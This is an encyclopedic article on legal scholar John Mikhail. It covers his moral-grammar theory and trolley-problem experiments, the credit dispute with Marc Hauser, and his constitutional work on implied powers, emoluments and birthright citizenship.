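# John Mikhail: his career and his work on moral judgment, law and machines

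## Education, career and the dispute over credit with Marc Hauser

John Mikhail is a philosopher and legal scholar at Georgetown University Law Center in Washington, D.C. He is known for two bodies of work. The older is a theory in moral psychology that people judge acts right or wrong by unconscious rules resembling the grammar of a language. The other is historical research on the United States Constitution, much of it about powers it gives the federal government without listing them. He has written one book, *Elements of Moral Cognition* (2011), and more than fifty articles, chapters and reviews.

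Georgetown Law lists Mikhail as Carroll Professor of Jurisprudence, a chair he has held since 2020, with secondary appointments in the university's philosophy department and cognitive science program. His 2024 curriculum vitae also lists him as senior editor of the *Journal of American Constitutional History*, a peer-reviewed online journal. In fall 2026, the journal's masthead had no senior editors and listed him among thirteen "senior editorial advisors". It is unclear whether his duties also changed.

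### The idea he started from

Mikhail's research grew out of a comparison between morality and the linguist Noam Chomsky's account of language. Chomsky argues from the fact that English speakers can produce and understand sentences nobody has spoken before, and can usually tell at once whether a new string of words is well formed. The number of such sentences is unlimited but the mind is finite, so memorized sentences cannot explain the ability. The mind must therefore hold a limited set of rules for building sentences out of words and phrase patterns, which linguists call a generative grammar. These rules are mostly unconscious. English speakers hear that "big red barn" is right and "red big barn" is odd, but often cannot say why.

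Chomsky also held that all humans share an inborn basis, which he called universal grammar, for learning any such grammar. Some philosophers and linguists dispute this because they think he discounts the diversity of human languages, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Noam Chomsky*.

The philosopher John Rawls brought the comparison into ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). His linguistic analogy, in the book's ninth section, likens describing people's sense of justice to a linguist's task of describing what a speaker knows about grammar. Mark Phelan's review of *Elements of Moral Cognition* explains how Mikhail reads the parallel. A person with a finite mind can judge any number of new acts permissible or impermissible, so, as with language, the mind must be using a system of rules. Mikhail calls this system a moral grammar.

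On this reading, Rawls also borrowed two working habits from linguistics. The first was to look for the principles that drive people's moral judgments, which may differ from the ones they profess, just as speakers are poor guides to the rules they follow. The second was to discount some moral judgments because they reflect haste or self-interest more than moral capacity, much as slips of the tongue reveal little about a speaker's grammar. Rawls therefore wanted to work from "considered judgments", the ones least likely to be distorted in this way. He then adjusted general principles and judgments about cases to each other until they cohered, a state he called reflective equilibrium.

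Rawls wrote little about this, and Phelan points out that the argument from the limitless number of new acts rests on a single sentence. Phelan also expected philosophers to resist Mikhail's larger claim that Rawls's book is mainly a work of moral psychology and only secondarily an account of how people ought to live. Mikhail nonetheless treated the comparison as the outline of a science that nobody had yet developed.

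### Training

Mikhail's first degree was in political science, from Amherst College in 1991. Later, as a graduate student in philosophy at Cornell, he spent two successive years at other universities. He spent the first, 1994–95, in Harvard's philosophy department, where Rawls had long taught. His adviser there was T.M. Scanlon, a moral philosopher whose own theory bases morality on principles for living together that no one could reasonably reject.

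He spent the second year in the Department of Brain and Cognitive Sciences at MIT, under the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke. Spelke studies what infants understand about objects and people before anyone has taught them. Mikhail suspected that part of morality might be innate, and her work offered the closest thing to a ready-made method for studying it. She became his first scientific collaborator. In 1998 they and Cristina Sorrentino published "Toward a Universal Moral Grammar", a single page in the proceedings of the Cognitive Science Society. Mikhail went on using the phrase "universal moral grammar" for the innate part of moral grammar, which he thinks all humans share and children use to acquire the rest. He was a lecturer and research affiliate in the MIT department from 1997 to 2000, and spoke at conferences on child development in 1999 and 2001.

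Cornell awarded him the doctorate in 2000. The dissertation, *Rawls' Linguistic Analogy*, examines the "generative grammar" model of moral theory in *A Theory of Justice*. Allen Wood, a Kant scholar, chaired the committee. The other members were the philosopher of language Jason Stanley, Richard Miller, and Chomsky, whose ideas about language Mikhail was applying to ethics.

By then he was already in law school. Stanford gave him a prize for first-year research and writing in 1999–2000, the same academic year in which he finished at Cornell, and a law degree in 2002. His thesis there, under Thomas Grey and Mark Kelman, bears the title *Aspects of the Theory of Moral Cognition*, an echo of Chomsky's *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965). It investigates whether people have intuitive knowledge of four principles:

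- the prohibition of intentional battery, which in law means harmful or offensive contact with another person's body;
- the rescue principle, a duty to save others from serious harm when one can do so at reasonable cost;
- the first principle of practical reason, which tells a person to pursue good and avoid evil;
- the principle of double effect, under which a harm may be permissible as a foreseen side effect of a good end, though not as the means to it.

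Mikhail had argued in his dissertation that a moral grammar was worth looking for. His legal training gave him concepts precise enough to write down some of its rules, because lawyers have spent centuries sorting acts by intention, cause and consent.

Mikhail then worked as a litigation associate in the Palo Alto office of Simpson, Thacher & Bartlett from June to December 2002, and afterward spent a year in Miami as law clerk to Judge Rosemary Barkett of the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. Neither job had an obvious influence on his publications. He continued his research during this period, and between November 2003 and January 2004 he gave talks at eight law schools, including Georgetown.

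### Georgetown and the main collaborators

Georgetown hired him as an associate professor of law in 2004 and gave him tenure in 2009. He was an associate dean for international programs from 2011 to 2013 and for research from 2017 to 2020. His courses have included torts, constitutional law and a class called "Law, Mind, and Brain". Most of his writing before 2014 concerns moral cognition. That year he published a long article on the Constitution's "necessary and proper" clauses, and constitutional history has since made up the larger share of his work. He has continued to work on moral cognition, much of it with collaborators.

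Mikhail collaborated with Marc Hauser, then a psychologist at Harvard who studied the evolution of language and cognition in monkeys and humans. Hauser's laboratory could test moral intuitions on a large scale, and Mikhail had a theory of what those intuitions should look like. In February 2007, they published a paper in *Mind & Language* with Fiery Cushman, Liane Young and R. Kang-Xing Jin on the gap between people's moral judgments and the reasons they give for them.

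Sydney Levine later wrote her doctorate at Rutgers, under the psychologist Alan Leslie, on moral rules and how the mind represents them. Mikhail counts her among the doctoral students he has worked with, and she calls him a collaborator in her MIT Media Lab biography. In 2018 the three published two experimental papers on how people mentally break down an act before they judge it, the part of Mikhail's theory that most needed testing. Levine is now an assistant professor of psychology at New York University, a post she was due to start in spring 2026, according to her Knight First Amendment Institute profile. She is also a part-time visiting research scientist at Google DeepMind, and her laboratory studies human moral judgment and the safety of AI systems.

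### The dispute over credit

The dispute concerns *Moral Minds*, a 2006 book for general readers that Hauser wrote alone. Mikhail had finished his dissertation in 2000 and had given a talk in November 2002 in Harvard's psychology department, where Hauser taught. *Moral Minds* argues that humans have evolved a moral instinct based on a "universal moral grammar", a set of principles for assessing what an agent believed and wanted and how the act affected others' welfare. In the acknowledgments, Hauser thanked Mikhail, "whose thesis on Rawls' linguistic analogy greatly influenced my own thinking."

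Mikhail's own book, *Elements of Moral Cognition*, came out five years later. It returns to the subject of his dissertation, defends Rawls's analogy and makes a first attempt at writing out the moral grammar. Chomsky endorsed it, saying that the project "resurrects fundamental themes of traditional moral philosophy and Enlightenment rationalism". Balkinization (2013), a legal blog to which Mikhail contributes, printed the endorsement when the paperback appeared. Phelan found the book "both enlightening and frustrating", and so dense that he feared many readers would give up midway. The order of publication is part of the background to the quarrel, because although Mikhail had published articles in the meantime, a reader who wanted a book on the theory between 2006 and 2011 would have found it under Hauser's name.

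Gilbert Harman, a Princeton philosopher who also endorsed the book, posted an essay on his website in September 2011 about what Hauser owed to Mikhail. In a chapter on the moral faculty, Hauser, Young and Cushman (2008) had named Harman first among recent defenders of the comparison between moral and linguistic knowledge, for work he published in 1977. Hauser had resigned from Harvard in August 2011 over research misconduct that did not involve his work with Mikhail. The US Office of Research Integrity detailed the misconduct, which included fabricating data in a 2002 paper on tamarin monkeys, in the Federal Register's *Findings of Research Misconduct* (2012).

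Harman quickly withdrew the first version of his essay. The philosopher Brian Leiter had linked to it on his blog on the morning of September 26. Later that day, Leiter Reports' *More Academic Integrity Problems for Marc Hauser?* (2011) carried a note from Harman, who said he had taken the essay down because it "was misleading in suggesting that I agreed with the 'case' against Hauser" and because he had received many comments that called for serious revisions.

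A revised version was online in October, together with a two-page reply from Hauser, and The Harvard Crimson reported on both. Harman now wrote that some of the central ideas and many of the details of *Moral Minds* seemed to him clearly indebted to Mikhail, and that Hauser had not acknowledged most of this debt. He counted nine citations of Mikhail in the book, including the acknowledgments, and listed places where he thought Mikhail deserved credit but had not received it. He also collected plagiarism policies from several universities, including Harvard, that treat the theft of ideas as plagiarism. He did not insist that *Moral Minds* was plagiarism, but wrote that either way it made "inappropriate use of Mikhail's work".

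Harman reported that some of his colleagues disagreed with him about both the citations and the word plagiarism. Some of them held that citation standards are much looser when an author writes for a wide audience. Hauser similarly distinguished a trade book that draws together empirical research from an academic treatise in philosophy, and said that Harman's criteria would wrongly convict whole libraries of books and journals. He acknowledged Mikhail's influence and defended his citations as adequate. He said that Chomsky was the main intellectual influence on the book and that the accusations "confuse ordinary intellectual influence for malfeasance".

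Hauser's writing from before the quarrel gives him some support, as it suggests he was not trying to hide Mikhail's role. Answering a newspaper review of *Moral Minds* in *Prospect* magazine, he said that the book built on Chomsky's general insights, on more specific ideas of Rawls's, and most recently on the work of Mikhail and another philosopher, Susan Dwyer. The 2008 chapter cites Mikhail's work from 2000 in its opening paragraphs, credits the logic of the argument to Chomsky, and traces its spirit back to Adam Smith. But Harman's narrower complaint was about whether someone reading *Moral Minds* could tell that a particular idea was Mikhail's, and acknowledgments printed elsewhere do not answer it.

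Both projects, however, draw on Chomsky and Rawls. Anyone who applied their ideas to moral psychology would have reached some of the same conclusions, so a broad similarity is weak evidence of borrowing. The dispute depends mostly on the details that Harman listed and on how fully a popular book should credit the sources it uses.

Leiter took a firmer view than Harman's dissenting colleagues, writing in Leiter Reports' *Harman v. Hauser on Plagiarism from the Work of John Mikhail* (2011) that theft of ideas clearly counts as plagiarism. He said many bad cases go unnoticed because the ideas existed only in conversation, which was not true here. He referred readers to both documents for the details. Harman declined to comment to the *Crimson*, and the October version seems to have been his last public statement on the subject. Mikhail appears to have made no public statement about it.

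## His theory that moral judgment follows unconscious rules

The theory behind the credit dispute rests on two arguments, one that people have a moral grammar and one that part of it is innate. Mikhail draws both from a comparison with language in *Moral Intuitions and Moral Nativism* (2020), a chapter for *The Oxford Handbook of Moral Psychology*.

Mikhail's argument for moral grammar, which he found in Rawls, is that people can judge any number of new acts, so they must be using rules that sort acts into forbidden, permissible and obligatory. In *Toward a Universal Moral Grammar*, Mikhail, Sorrentino and Spelke (1998) noticed that a small change in the wording of a story could shift people's verdict on it. They proposed that people apply the rules to a mental representation of the act, so the verdict depends on that representation and not on surface features of the description. Mikhail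 calls this representation a structural description.

The argument from the poverty of the moral stimulus concerns where the rules come from. Parents tell children not to hit, but they rarely explain when a harm counts as a means and when it counts as a side effect. Most adults could not explain the difference. Mikhail and colleagues reasoned that people cannot explicitly teach children moral principles they are unaware of holding. They concluded that these principles grow out of an innate faculty, a view known as moral nativism. Critics have mostly attacked this last step, because children might also work out an unstated rule from examples.

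### The model applied to two trolley cases

Mikhail developed his model using the trolley problems, imaginary cases that the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson made famous. In the bystander case, a runaway train is about to kill five people, and a bystander can turn it onto a side track where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a heavy man off a bridge into the train's path. Most people approve of turning the train and condemn pushing the man. Both acts kill one person and save five, so the number of deaths cannot explain the difference.

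On Mikhail's account, the mind builds a structural description of each act in stages. Demont (2013), in *John Mikhail on Moral Intuitions*, sets out the order:

1. The mind puts the events in time. The bystander throws the switch, the train changes track, and then it hits the man. On the footbridge, the push comes first, then the collision, and the five are safe only after that.
2. It works out what caused what. Turning the train has two separate results, the rescue and the collision with the man. On the footbridge there is a single chain, in which the collision stops the train and so saves the five.
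3. It labels the effects. A death is bad, and saving someone from death is good.
4. It assigns intentions, on the presumption that the agent is aiming at the good effect. Saving the five is therefore the end. Whatever the agent brings about in order to reach that end is a means, and the remaining effects are side effects.
5. It checks the act against basic legal wrongs, chiefly battery and homicide. Battery here means touching a person without that person's "express, implied or hypothetical consent".

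Mikhail draws the result as a tree. He took the idea from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who analyzed how people do one thing by doing another, as when someone saves five people by turning a train. The trunk runs from the person's first bodily movement up to their goal, and side effects branch off it.

Both trees contain a battery and a homicide, but in different places. In the bystander case, the train strikes the man without his consent and kills him. Both events are on a side branch, because the five would be just as safe if the side track were empty. In the footbridge case, pushing the man is a battery, and it is on the trunk because the plan works only if his body stops the train. His death is still a side effect, since the plan would still work if he survived. The model therefore needs a rule against battery as well as one against homicide, because the death is a side effect in both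 cases and a rule against homicide alone would not distinguish them.

The principle of double effect then determines the verdict. In Mikhail's version, an act that would otherwise be forbidden may be permissible if the agent intends only the good effects and not the forbidden act itself, the good outweighs the bad, and no morally better option is available. Turning the train meets these conditions, but pushing the man does not, because the agent intends the battery.

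The model also needs a rule for acts that no prohibition covers. Mikhail uses the principle of natural liberty, which permits all such acts. He lists it first among the deontic rules in *Elements of Moral Cognition*, ahead of the prohibitions of battery and homicide.

### The experiments

Mikhail and colleagues ran three experiments in 1998 with 125 adults in total, aged 18 to 60. Men and women gave much the same verdicts, which matched the predictions from the trees. When the researchers asked for reasons, people offered widely different principles and could not state the ones that fit their own answers. Many seemed puzzled by how strong their intuitions were.

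*A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (Hauser, Cushman and colleagues, 2007), which Mikhail co-authored, reports an online version of the test. Some 5,000 visitors to a Harvard website judged the dilemmas between September 2003 and January 2004. Eighty-nine percent found it permissible for a passenger named Denise to turn the train, but only 11 percent found it permissible for Frank to push the man off the footbridge.

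But Frank also touches his victim, and he creates a new danger, whereas Denise redirects an existing one. The researchers therefore wrote a closer pair of cases, in which Ned and Oscar each throw a switch that sends the train onto a side track that loops back toward the five people. In Ned's case, a heavy man on the loop will stop the train. In Oscar's case, a heavy object will stop it, and a man is standing in front of the object. Hitting the man is a means for Ned and a side effect for Oscar. Approval was 56 percent for Ned's act and 72 percent for Oscar's.

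The same pattern appeared in every group large enough to test, whether the researchers divided people by age, sex, religion or education. This is weaker support for a universal grammar than it may seem, because everyone answered in English and, although the visitors came from 120 countries, 2,218 of the 2,646 people in the comparison of Denise and Frank were from the United States.

The team then studied how 597 people who approved of Denise and condemned Frank explained the difference. They set aside 267 answers that were blank or added facts to the story, such as that a man's body could not stop a train. They accepted any other explanation that named a factual difference between the cases and said the judgment rested on it. Even by this lenient standard, 70 percent of the remaining 330 people failed. Some said it was a gut feeling. Others cited the number of lives saved for Denise and the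 wrongness of killing for Frank, but did not reconcile the two. Among people who had read some moral philosophy, only 41 percent gave a sufficient explanation, compared with 27 percent of the others.

These failures are a problem for the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's view that mature moral judgment comes from principles people can state. They give less support to moral grammar in particular. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt had already found that people struggle to justify condemning disgusting acts, and he took this as a sign that emotion produces the judgment.

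Neither study tested directly whether people represent acts as the trees suggest. Levine, Leslie and Mikhail tried to do so in *The Mental Representation of Human Action* (2018) by asking people how the parts of an act relate to one another. Their first study, on two classic dilemmas, supported the trees but also produced some answers that did not fit the trees' predictions, which they tried to explain in three further studies. They then used the method on a less familiar case, and in a final study argued that it captured people's representations better than an alternative approach.

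The other 2018 paper, *Presumed Innocent?* by Levine, Mikhail and Leslie, concerns how people decide which of an act's effects the agent intended. For example, a student who raises a hand may signal a question and also hit someone who is just standing up. Psychologists had proposed that observers look for the goal that the act achieves most efficiently, but this does not help when the act achieves two things equally well. The paper proposed a "good intention prior", meaning that when an act has one good and one bad effect, observers presume the agent intended the good one unless they learn otherwise. Experiments with adults and preschool children supported this.

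Demont had objected to this part of the model, arguing that if pursuing good is an innate instinct, wrongdoers must have defective instincts and would need treatment instead of punishment. But Levine and colleagues treat the presumption as an observer's first guess about someone else, which evidence can overturn. On that reading, it implies nothing about what is wrong with people who do harm.

### Whether people use these rules

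A set of rules can match people's answers without producing them. The cases of Ned and Oscar are the best evidence that people are sensitive to the distinction between means and side effects, because both men throw a switch and neither touches anyone. Mikhail has also reported 48 percent approval for Ned and 62 percent for Oscar, a gap of about the same size.

The gap is real but small, at 14 to 16 percentage points compared with 78 between Denise and Frank, so most of the reaction against Frank probably comes from something else, such as the physical contact or the new danger. The model also fits poorly with the finding that about half of the respondents approved of Ned, whose act it classes as forbidden.

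Individuals' answers are even weaker evidence. When the same people judged both Ned and Oscar in one session, only 5.8 percent judged them differently. Hauser and colleagues suspected that people were giving matching answers because the two stories were nearly identical. So they found people who had seen only one of the stories and had answered it as double effect predicts, and asked them about the other an average of 20 weeks later. Of the 207 who replied, only 33 percent approved of Oscar and condemned Ned, even though all of them had been chosen for having already given one of those two answers.

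Mikhail can reply that some answers are mistakes, much as linguists discount slips of the tongue. Demont thinks this reply is risky. If psychologists decide which judgments reflect people's underlying moral competence, and revise that decision as they build their theory, they may count only the judgments the theory predicts. They would need a way to pick out reliable judgments before they know whether the theory fits them.

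The main rival explanation is emotion. The psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues argued in 2001 that harming someone up close sets off a strong emotional response, and that this is why people reject pushing the man. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral judgments and intuitions* notes that patients whose brain injuries have dulled their emotions tend to judge cases like the footbridge by the number of lives saved. This suggests that emotion helps cause the usual verdict.

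Defenders of moral grammar reply that emotion comes too late to be the basis of moral judgment. As Cushman, Young and Greene (2010) describe the argument in *Our multi-system moral psychology*, people must work out who did what to whom, and with what intention, before they can feel that an act is wrong. Mikhail, in *Any Animal Whatever*, also questioned what Greene's brain-scanning experiment had measured. By his count, 22 of its 25 "personal" dilemmas describe what a lawyer would recognize as intentional battery or murder, and two more involve rape or sexual battery. People in the scanner may have been reacting to serious crimes rather than to closeness itself.

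I find the timing argument convincing as far as it goes, but people could analyze an act without using Mikhail's rules.

Cushman and Young (2011) offer one way this could happen. Suppose John rolls a ball toward some pins, while Jane stands by and lets a ball roll into them. People may see John as causing and intending the pins' fall more than Jane does, although nothing moral is at stake. If people already draw such distinctions when they think about cause and intention, the distinctions may carry over into their moral judgments. Those judgments would then follow the pattern of double effect without a separate moral rule for it.

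### Whether the rules are innate

The philosopher Jesse Prinz accepts that people everywhere have moral rules but denies that this makes morality innate. In *Is Morality Innate?* (2007), he finds the evidence for nativism unpersuasive and thinks people like the idea partly because it is flattering to humans. In *Moral Nativism* (2010), Sterelny agrees with nativists that moral thinking develops reliably and is probably an evolved adaptation, but he credits much of this to adults, who organize the world in which children learn. He finds no version of the poverty of the stimulus argument persuasive for morality.

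Demont questions where a child would get the concept of battery. The child needs it because, in Mikhail's model, labeling a death as bad does not forbid anything, and the prohibition comes only with the legal definitions. If the concept is innate, Demont finds it hard to imagine what would verify that a child grasps a definition involving express, implied or hypothetical consent. If the child has absorbed it from outside, that part of the model is not innate.

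Mikhail answered critics in 2013 and made a broader case in *Moral Intuitions and Moral Nativism*, which appeared in the handbook in 2022. He cites studies of infants and toddlers, young children's intuitive grasp of legal distinctions, empathy in other primates, the brain, and moral universals. This evidence makes it more plausible that children start with some moral capacities, but much of it, such as the work on compassion and empathy, does not bear on whether they start with rules as specific as double effect. His own experimental work with Levine and colleagues is also more cautious than his nativism, since it leaves open whether the good intention prior is innate or learned from experience. Researchers more generally have moved away from strong nativism toward an interest in "moral learning", according to the review *The Neuroscience of Moral Judgment*.

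The most testable alternative, developed by the philosopher Shaun Nichols, is that people learn moral rules by general-purpose reasoning from evidence. One test concerns closure principles, the rules people use for acts that no known rule mentions. Mikhail's principle of natural liberty permits all such acts, while the opposite principle, residual prohibition, forbids them. If natural liberty were a fixed part of moral grammar, people should apply it whatever rules they had learned.

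Nichols and Gaus (2018), in *Unspoken Rules*, found that whether people think an unmentioned act is allowed depends on the rules they have learned. Adults read about a farm where mice must follow rules about which barns they may enter. Those who learned that two barns were forbidden inferred that a third was allowed, while those who learned that two were allowed inferred that the third was forbidden. Both inferences make sense if the person teaching the rules knows them and is trying to be informative, since there is little point in listing the forbidden barns unless the others are open.

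Mikhail's principle still had some support, however. People who learned one prohibition and one permission still tended to infer that a new act was permitted, which suggests that liberty may be a default. The tendency was weaker when the new act might do harm.

Mikhail and Nichols then worked on the question together. In *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023) repeated the barn experiment with 80 adults and got the same result. On a six-point scale, adults rated the permissibility of entering a new barn at 5.74 after learning two prohibitions and at 1.93 after learning two permissions. Another 40 adults learned that mice must visit two barns. They leaned toward thinking that visiting a third barn was not forbidden, but their average permissibility rating, 4.02, was not reliably above the midpoint of 3.5.

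The researchers also tested 103 children aged four to six. After two prohibitions, 25 of 35 children said the new barn was okay, and the older ones were more likely to say so. After two permissions, 23 of 34 said it was not okay, a result just short of statistical significance. Children differed most from adults after learning what mice have to do, when 23 of 33 said the new barn was not okay. Stegall and colleagues suggest that young children are strict about norms or tend to confuse what one ought to do with what one can do.

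*Reasoning Beyond Explicit Rules* (2026), apparently the full version of this project, reports results from 115 adults and 120 children. Both groups again used closure principles, but until age five, children who learned prohibitions tended to treat new acts as forbidden too. This is hard to reconcile with natural liberty as an innate starting point, since the youngest children should then have shown it most clearly. It is a weaker objection to the rest of moral grammar, because rules about which barns a mouse may enter are arbitrary and breaking them harms nobody. Children could learn how to extend such rules and still have an innate sense that hitting people is wrong.

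## His work on the Constitution and legal interpretation

Mikhail's main claim about the United States Constitution is that it gives the federal government powers beyond those it lists. Article I, Section 8 lists powers of Congress, such as collecting taxes, borrowing money and regulating commerce. Courts and textbooks usually hold that the federal government has only its listed powers and whatever it needs to carry them out. Mikhail thinks this view overlooks half of the Necessary and Proper Clause, which ends the list.

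### The Necessary and Proper Clause

Under that clause, Congress may make all laws that are "necessary and proper" for carrying out certain powers. Mikhail (2014), in *The Necessary and Proper Clauses*, argued that a faithful reading has to account for all of these powers. As the plural in his title suggests, he divides the clause into separate provisions, which cover:

- "the foregoing Powers", meaning those listed earlier in the section;
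- "all other Powers vested by this Constitution in the Government of the United States";
- other powers vested "in any Department or Officer thereof", such as those of the president and the courts.

Mikhail bases his argument on the words about the government of the United States. The Constitution expressly gives powers to Congress, the president and the courts, but never to the government as a whole. If the government had no powers beyond those of its departments and officers, these words would add nothing. He concludes that they refer to implied powers, which the Constitution grants without listing.

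He traces the words to James Wilson, a Pennsylvania lawyer on the committee that wrote the Constitutional Convention's first full draft in 1787. An early version by another member, John Rutledge, covered only "the foregoing Powers". Wilson added "all other powers" and for a time deleted Rutledge's phrase, but the committee's final draft included both phrases.

Pierce Butler of South Carolina drafted a narrower wording than Wilson's, mentioning only other powers vested in the legislature. In 1789, James Madison's first version of the Tenth Amendment, which reserves undelegated powers to the states or the people, assigned every delegated power to some department. Mikhail thinks this would have left Wilson's phrase with nothing to refer to, but Congress struck out Madison's language.

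### What the text implies

*The Constitution and the Philosophy of Language* (Mikhail 2015) borrows the philosopher Paul Grice's distinction between entailment and implicature. One statement entails another if the first cannot be true while the second is false. An implicature is weaker. Listeners infer it from what a speaker chose to say, assuming that the speaker is being cooperative. If a professor recommends a student only for being punctual and well dressed, readers infer that the student is not very good. But the professor could add, without contradicting himself, that the student is also brilliant. Grice called such inferences cancelable.

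Mikhail applied this test to the opening of Article I, which vests in Congress "all legislative Powers herein granted". Many lawyers take this to mean that Congress has no other powers. Mikhail pointed out that the framers could have added that Congress also has every power of the Swedish parliament, which would have been strange but not contradictory. The limit is therefore at most an implicature. He thinks Wilson's "all other Powers" cancels the similar suggestion that the list in Section 8 is complete.

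He then built an argument for a federal power to promote the general welfare:

1. The Necessary and Proper Clause implies that the government has powers beyond those of its departments and officers.
2. The United States is a legal corporation, meaning an artificial person that can own property, make contracts and sue.
3. A corporation has the implied power to fulfill its purposes.
4. According to the Preamble, the purposes of the United States include promoting the general welfare.
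5. The government therefore has an implied power to promote the general welfare, and Congress may make laws to carry it out.

Mikhail's argument would greatly change constitutional law. In 1918 the Supreme Court held that Congress could not outlaw child labor, and in 2012 five justices concluded that it could not require people to buy health insurance, although the Court upheld a tax on those who went without it. Mikhail noted that nobody had litigated these cases on the ground he proposed. He made only an initial case for it and left the familiar objections for later.

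Grice's test also exposes a weakness in the argument. Mikhail acknowledged that its first step is probably an implicature too, since the framers could have added that the government has no powers beyond those of its departments. The inference depends on assuming that they chose their words carefully and wasted none. The legal philosopher Andrei Marmor had warned that Grice's rules fit friendly conversation better than lawmaking, where people bargain and are sometimes vague on purpose. Mikhail agreed that the framers often behaved this way, but replied that some of Grice's rules can still apply when others fail.

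### The evidence from the founding

By 2022 Mikhail was defending a broader claim. *The Original Federalist Theory of Implied Powers* (Mikhail, 2023) contains his opening remarks from a debate with the constitutional scholar Michael McConnell. He described four kinds of implied power: those that any nation has under international law, those that any corporation has, power over matters that affect the general interest or that the states cannot handle, and power to fulfill the purposes for which the government was formed. He was "reasonably confident" that the Constitution's principal framers had intended all four.

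The theory explains why the Constitution contains no express power over some basic national matters, such as immigration and the recognition of foreign governments. On Mikhail's account, the framers left these powers implicit. If the government has only listed powers and those incidental to them, the framers seem to have overlooked these matters.

The campaign to ratify the Constitution is harder for him to explain, because Madison and Alexander Hamilton assured the public that the clause was harmless. The Independence Institute's *The Necessary and Proper Clause Grants Congress No Power* points out that Wilson himself gave the same assurance at Pennsylvania's ratifying convention. The institute regards the clause as a guide to interpreting the other grants of power.

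Mikhail replies that how the framers designed the Constitution is a different question from how they defended it. Its opponents warned repeatedly that the clause granted sweeping powers, and he thinks they read it correctly. Its supporters had reason not to admit this, because doing so could have prevented ratification. Slavery gave them another reason for caution, since a government with power to promote the general welfare might use it against slaveholders. In 1790, Benjamin Franklin signed a petition that asked Congress to use its power in this way.

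This is a plausible account of what Wilson wanted, but it creates a problem for anyone interested in the text's original public meaning. If supporters hid the broad reading from the people who ratified the Constitution, it is hard to say that those people adopted it. Mikhail's best answer is the 1791 debate over the first national bank, when members of the House defended implied powers in speeches they knew newspapers would print. These speeches show that the broad reading was respectable soon after ratification, but they are weaker evidence of what voters had understood three years earlier. Others also disagreed with the broad reading at the time. Mikhail (2014), in *Implied Powers and the Necessary and Proper Clause*, recounts that Virginia's House of Delegates condemned the federal takeover of state debts in 1790 because the Constitution had not "expressly granted" that power.

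### The dispute with Lawson and Seidman

The law professors Gary Lawson and Guy Seidman developed an opposing view in their 2017 book *"A Great Power of Attorney"*. They compared the Constitution to a document in which one person authorizes another to manage his affairs. The agent has the powers named in the document and lesser ones that go with them. On this view, the Necessary and Proper Clause covers only powers that are subordinate to a listed power and closely connected to it by custom or need.

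Mikhail (2019), in *Is the Constitution a Power of Attorney or a Corporate Charter?*, objected that their history of how the framers drafted the clause left out its second half. He argued that the Constitution is more like a corporate charter, which lawyers traditionally read generously, than a power of attorney. He listed founders who called the United States a corporation, including Chief Justice John Marshall, who in an 1811 case described it as a "grand corporation" with a charter.

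Lawson and Seidman agreed that the United States was a corporation, but said it existed before the Constitution. They argued that a new charter would normally mention the one it replaced. Mikhail answered that New Hampshire, Pennsylvania and Vermont had replaced their constitutions without naming the old ones, and that Article VI of the federal Constitution mentions debts incurred "under the Confederation".

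In *Authors' Response*, Lawson and Seidman (2019) replied that New Hampshire and Pennsylvania had at least included detailed provisions for the change of government, which the federal Constitution lacks. They also argued that parts of the old Articles of Confederation stayed in force for almost a year after ratification, which would be odd if a new charter had replaced them. But while they had put the odds at about 60 to 40 in favor of the power of attorney over the charter when they finished the book, they now put them at about even.

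They also offered other readings of the words Mikhail relies on. The phrase might refer to nothing, since legal documents often contain empty words. It might cover the ordinary powers of a corporation, such as owning property, suing and using a seal. They preferred to read it as an awkward reference to the powers of the separate houses of Congress.

The last possibility is the most damaging to Mikhail's larger claim. It treats the Constitution as a kind of charter and gives Wilson's phrase some effect, but it yields only a few modest powers. To derive a power to promote the general welfare, Mikhail needs his premise that a corporation may do whatever serves its purposes. He calls that premise the heart of the argument and concedes that contrary language in a charter could override it. His opponents can argue that a careful list of powers is such language.

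### The emoluments cases

Mikhail also took part in lawsuits over whether President Donald Trump could profit from government customers while in office. The Constitution forbids federal officeholders to accept an "emolument" from a foreign state without Congress's consent, and forbids the president to receive any emolument beyond his salary from the federal government or the states. Trump still owned hotels and other businesses that took money from governments. The Justice Department argued that an emolument was a "profit arising from office or employ", which would not include payment for a hotel room.

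In a 2017 working paper, Mikhail checked this definition against English dictionaries published from 1604 to 1806 and legal dictionaries going back to 1523. Every English dictionary that defined the word used at least one of the broader terms "profit", "advantage", "gain" and "benefit". More than 92 percent used only such terms, and fewer than 8 percent mentioned office or employment. None of the main legal dictionaries had an entry for the word, which suggests it was not a technical term.

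In July 2018, Judge Peter Messitte of the federal district court in Maryland relied on Mikhail's research into the meaning of "emolument" when he refused to dismiss a suit by Maryland and the District of Columbia. He held that the word covered any profit, gain or advantage of more than trivial value.

The survey is good evidence that "emolument" could have a broad meaning, but weaker evidence that it had that meaning in rules about public officials, because a dictionary does not show which sense readers would choose in a particular context. The Justice Department also pointed to early presidents who kept selling their farm produce, and warned that the broad reading could bar a president from earning interest on federal bonds.

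Mikhail filed briefs in three of the cases with the legal scholars and historians Jed Shugerman, Jack Rakove, Gautham Rao and Simon Stern. One brief contained a serious mistake about Seth Barrett Tillman, a legal scholar in Ireland who argued that the foreign emoluments rule did not cover the president. Part of his evidence was a 1793 list of federal officeholders and their pay, prepared by Hamilton, that left the president out. In a footnote, the historians faulted Tillman for overlooking another version that included the president, and cast doubt on the one he had used. Tillman's document was the original, signed by Hamilton. In October 2017 the historians corrected the footnote and publicly apologized to him. They still maintained that the rule covered the president, and Messitte later agreed.

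The litigation ended without a final answer. An appeals court ruled in February 2020 that members of Congress had no standing to sue, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case that October. In January 2021, after Trump had left office, the Court ordered the other two cases dismissed as moot and vacated the appeals court rulings that had let them continue.

### Birthright citizenship

In January 2025, Donald Trump issued an order denying citizenship to children born in the United States to parents who were there unlawfully or temporarily. Mikhail wrote about birthright citizenship that year with Marty Lederman, a Georgetown colleague. They had earlier worked together on a Supreme Court brief in *Bond v. United States*, a case about Congress's power to carry out a treaty. In March and April 2026, around the time the Court heard *Trump v. Barbara*, the challenge to Trump's order, Mikhail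 posted about the case and about *United States v. Wong Kim Ark*, the leading precedent.

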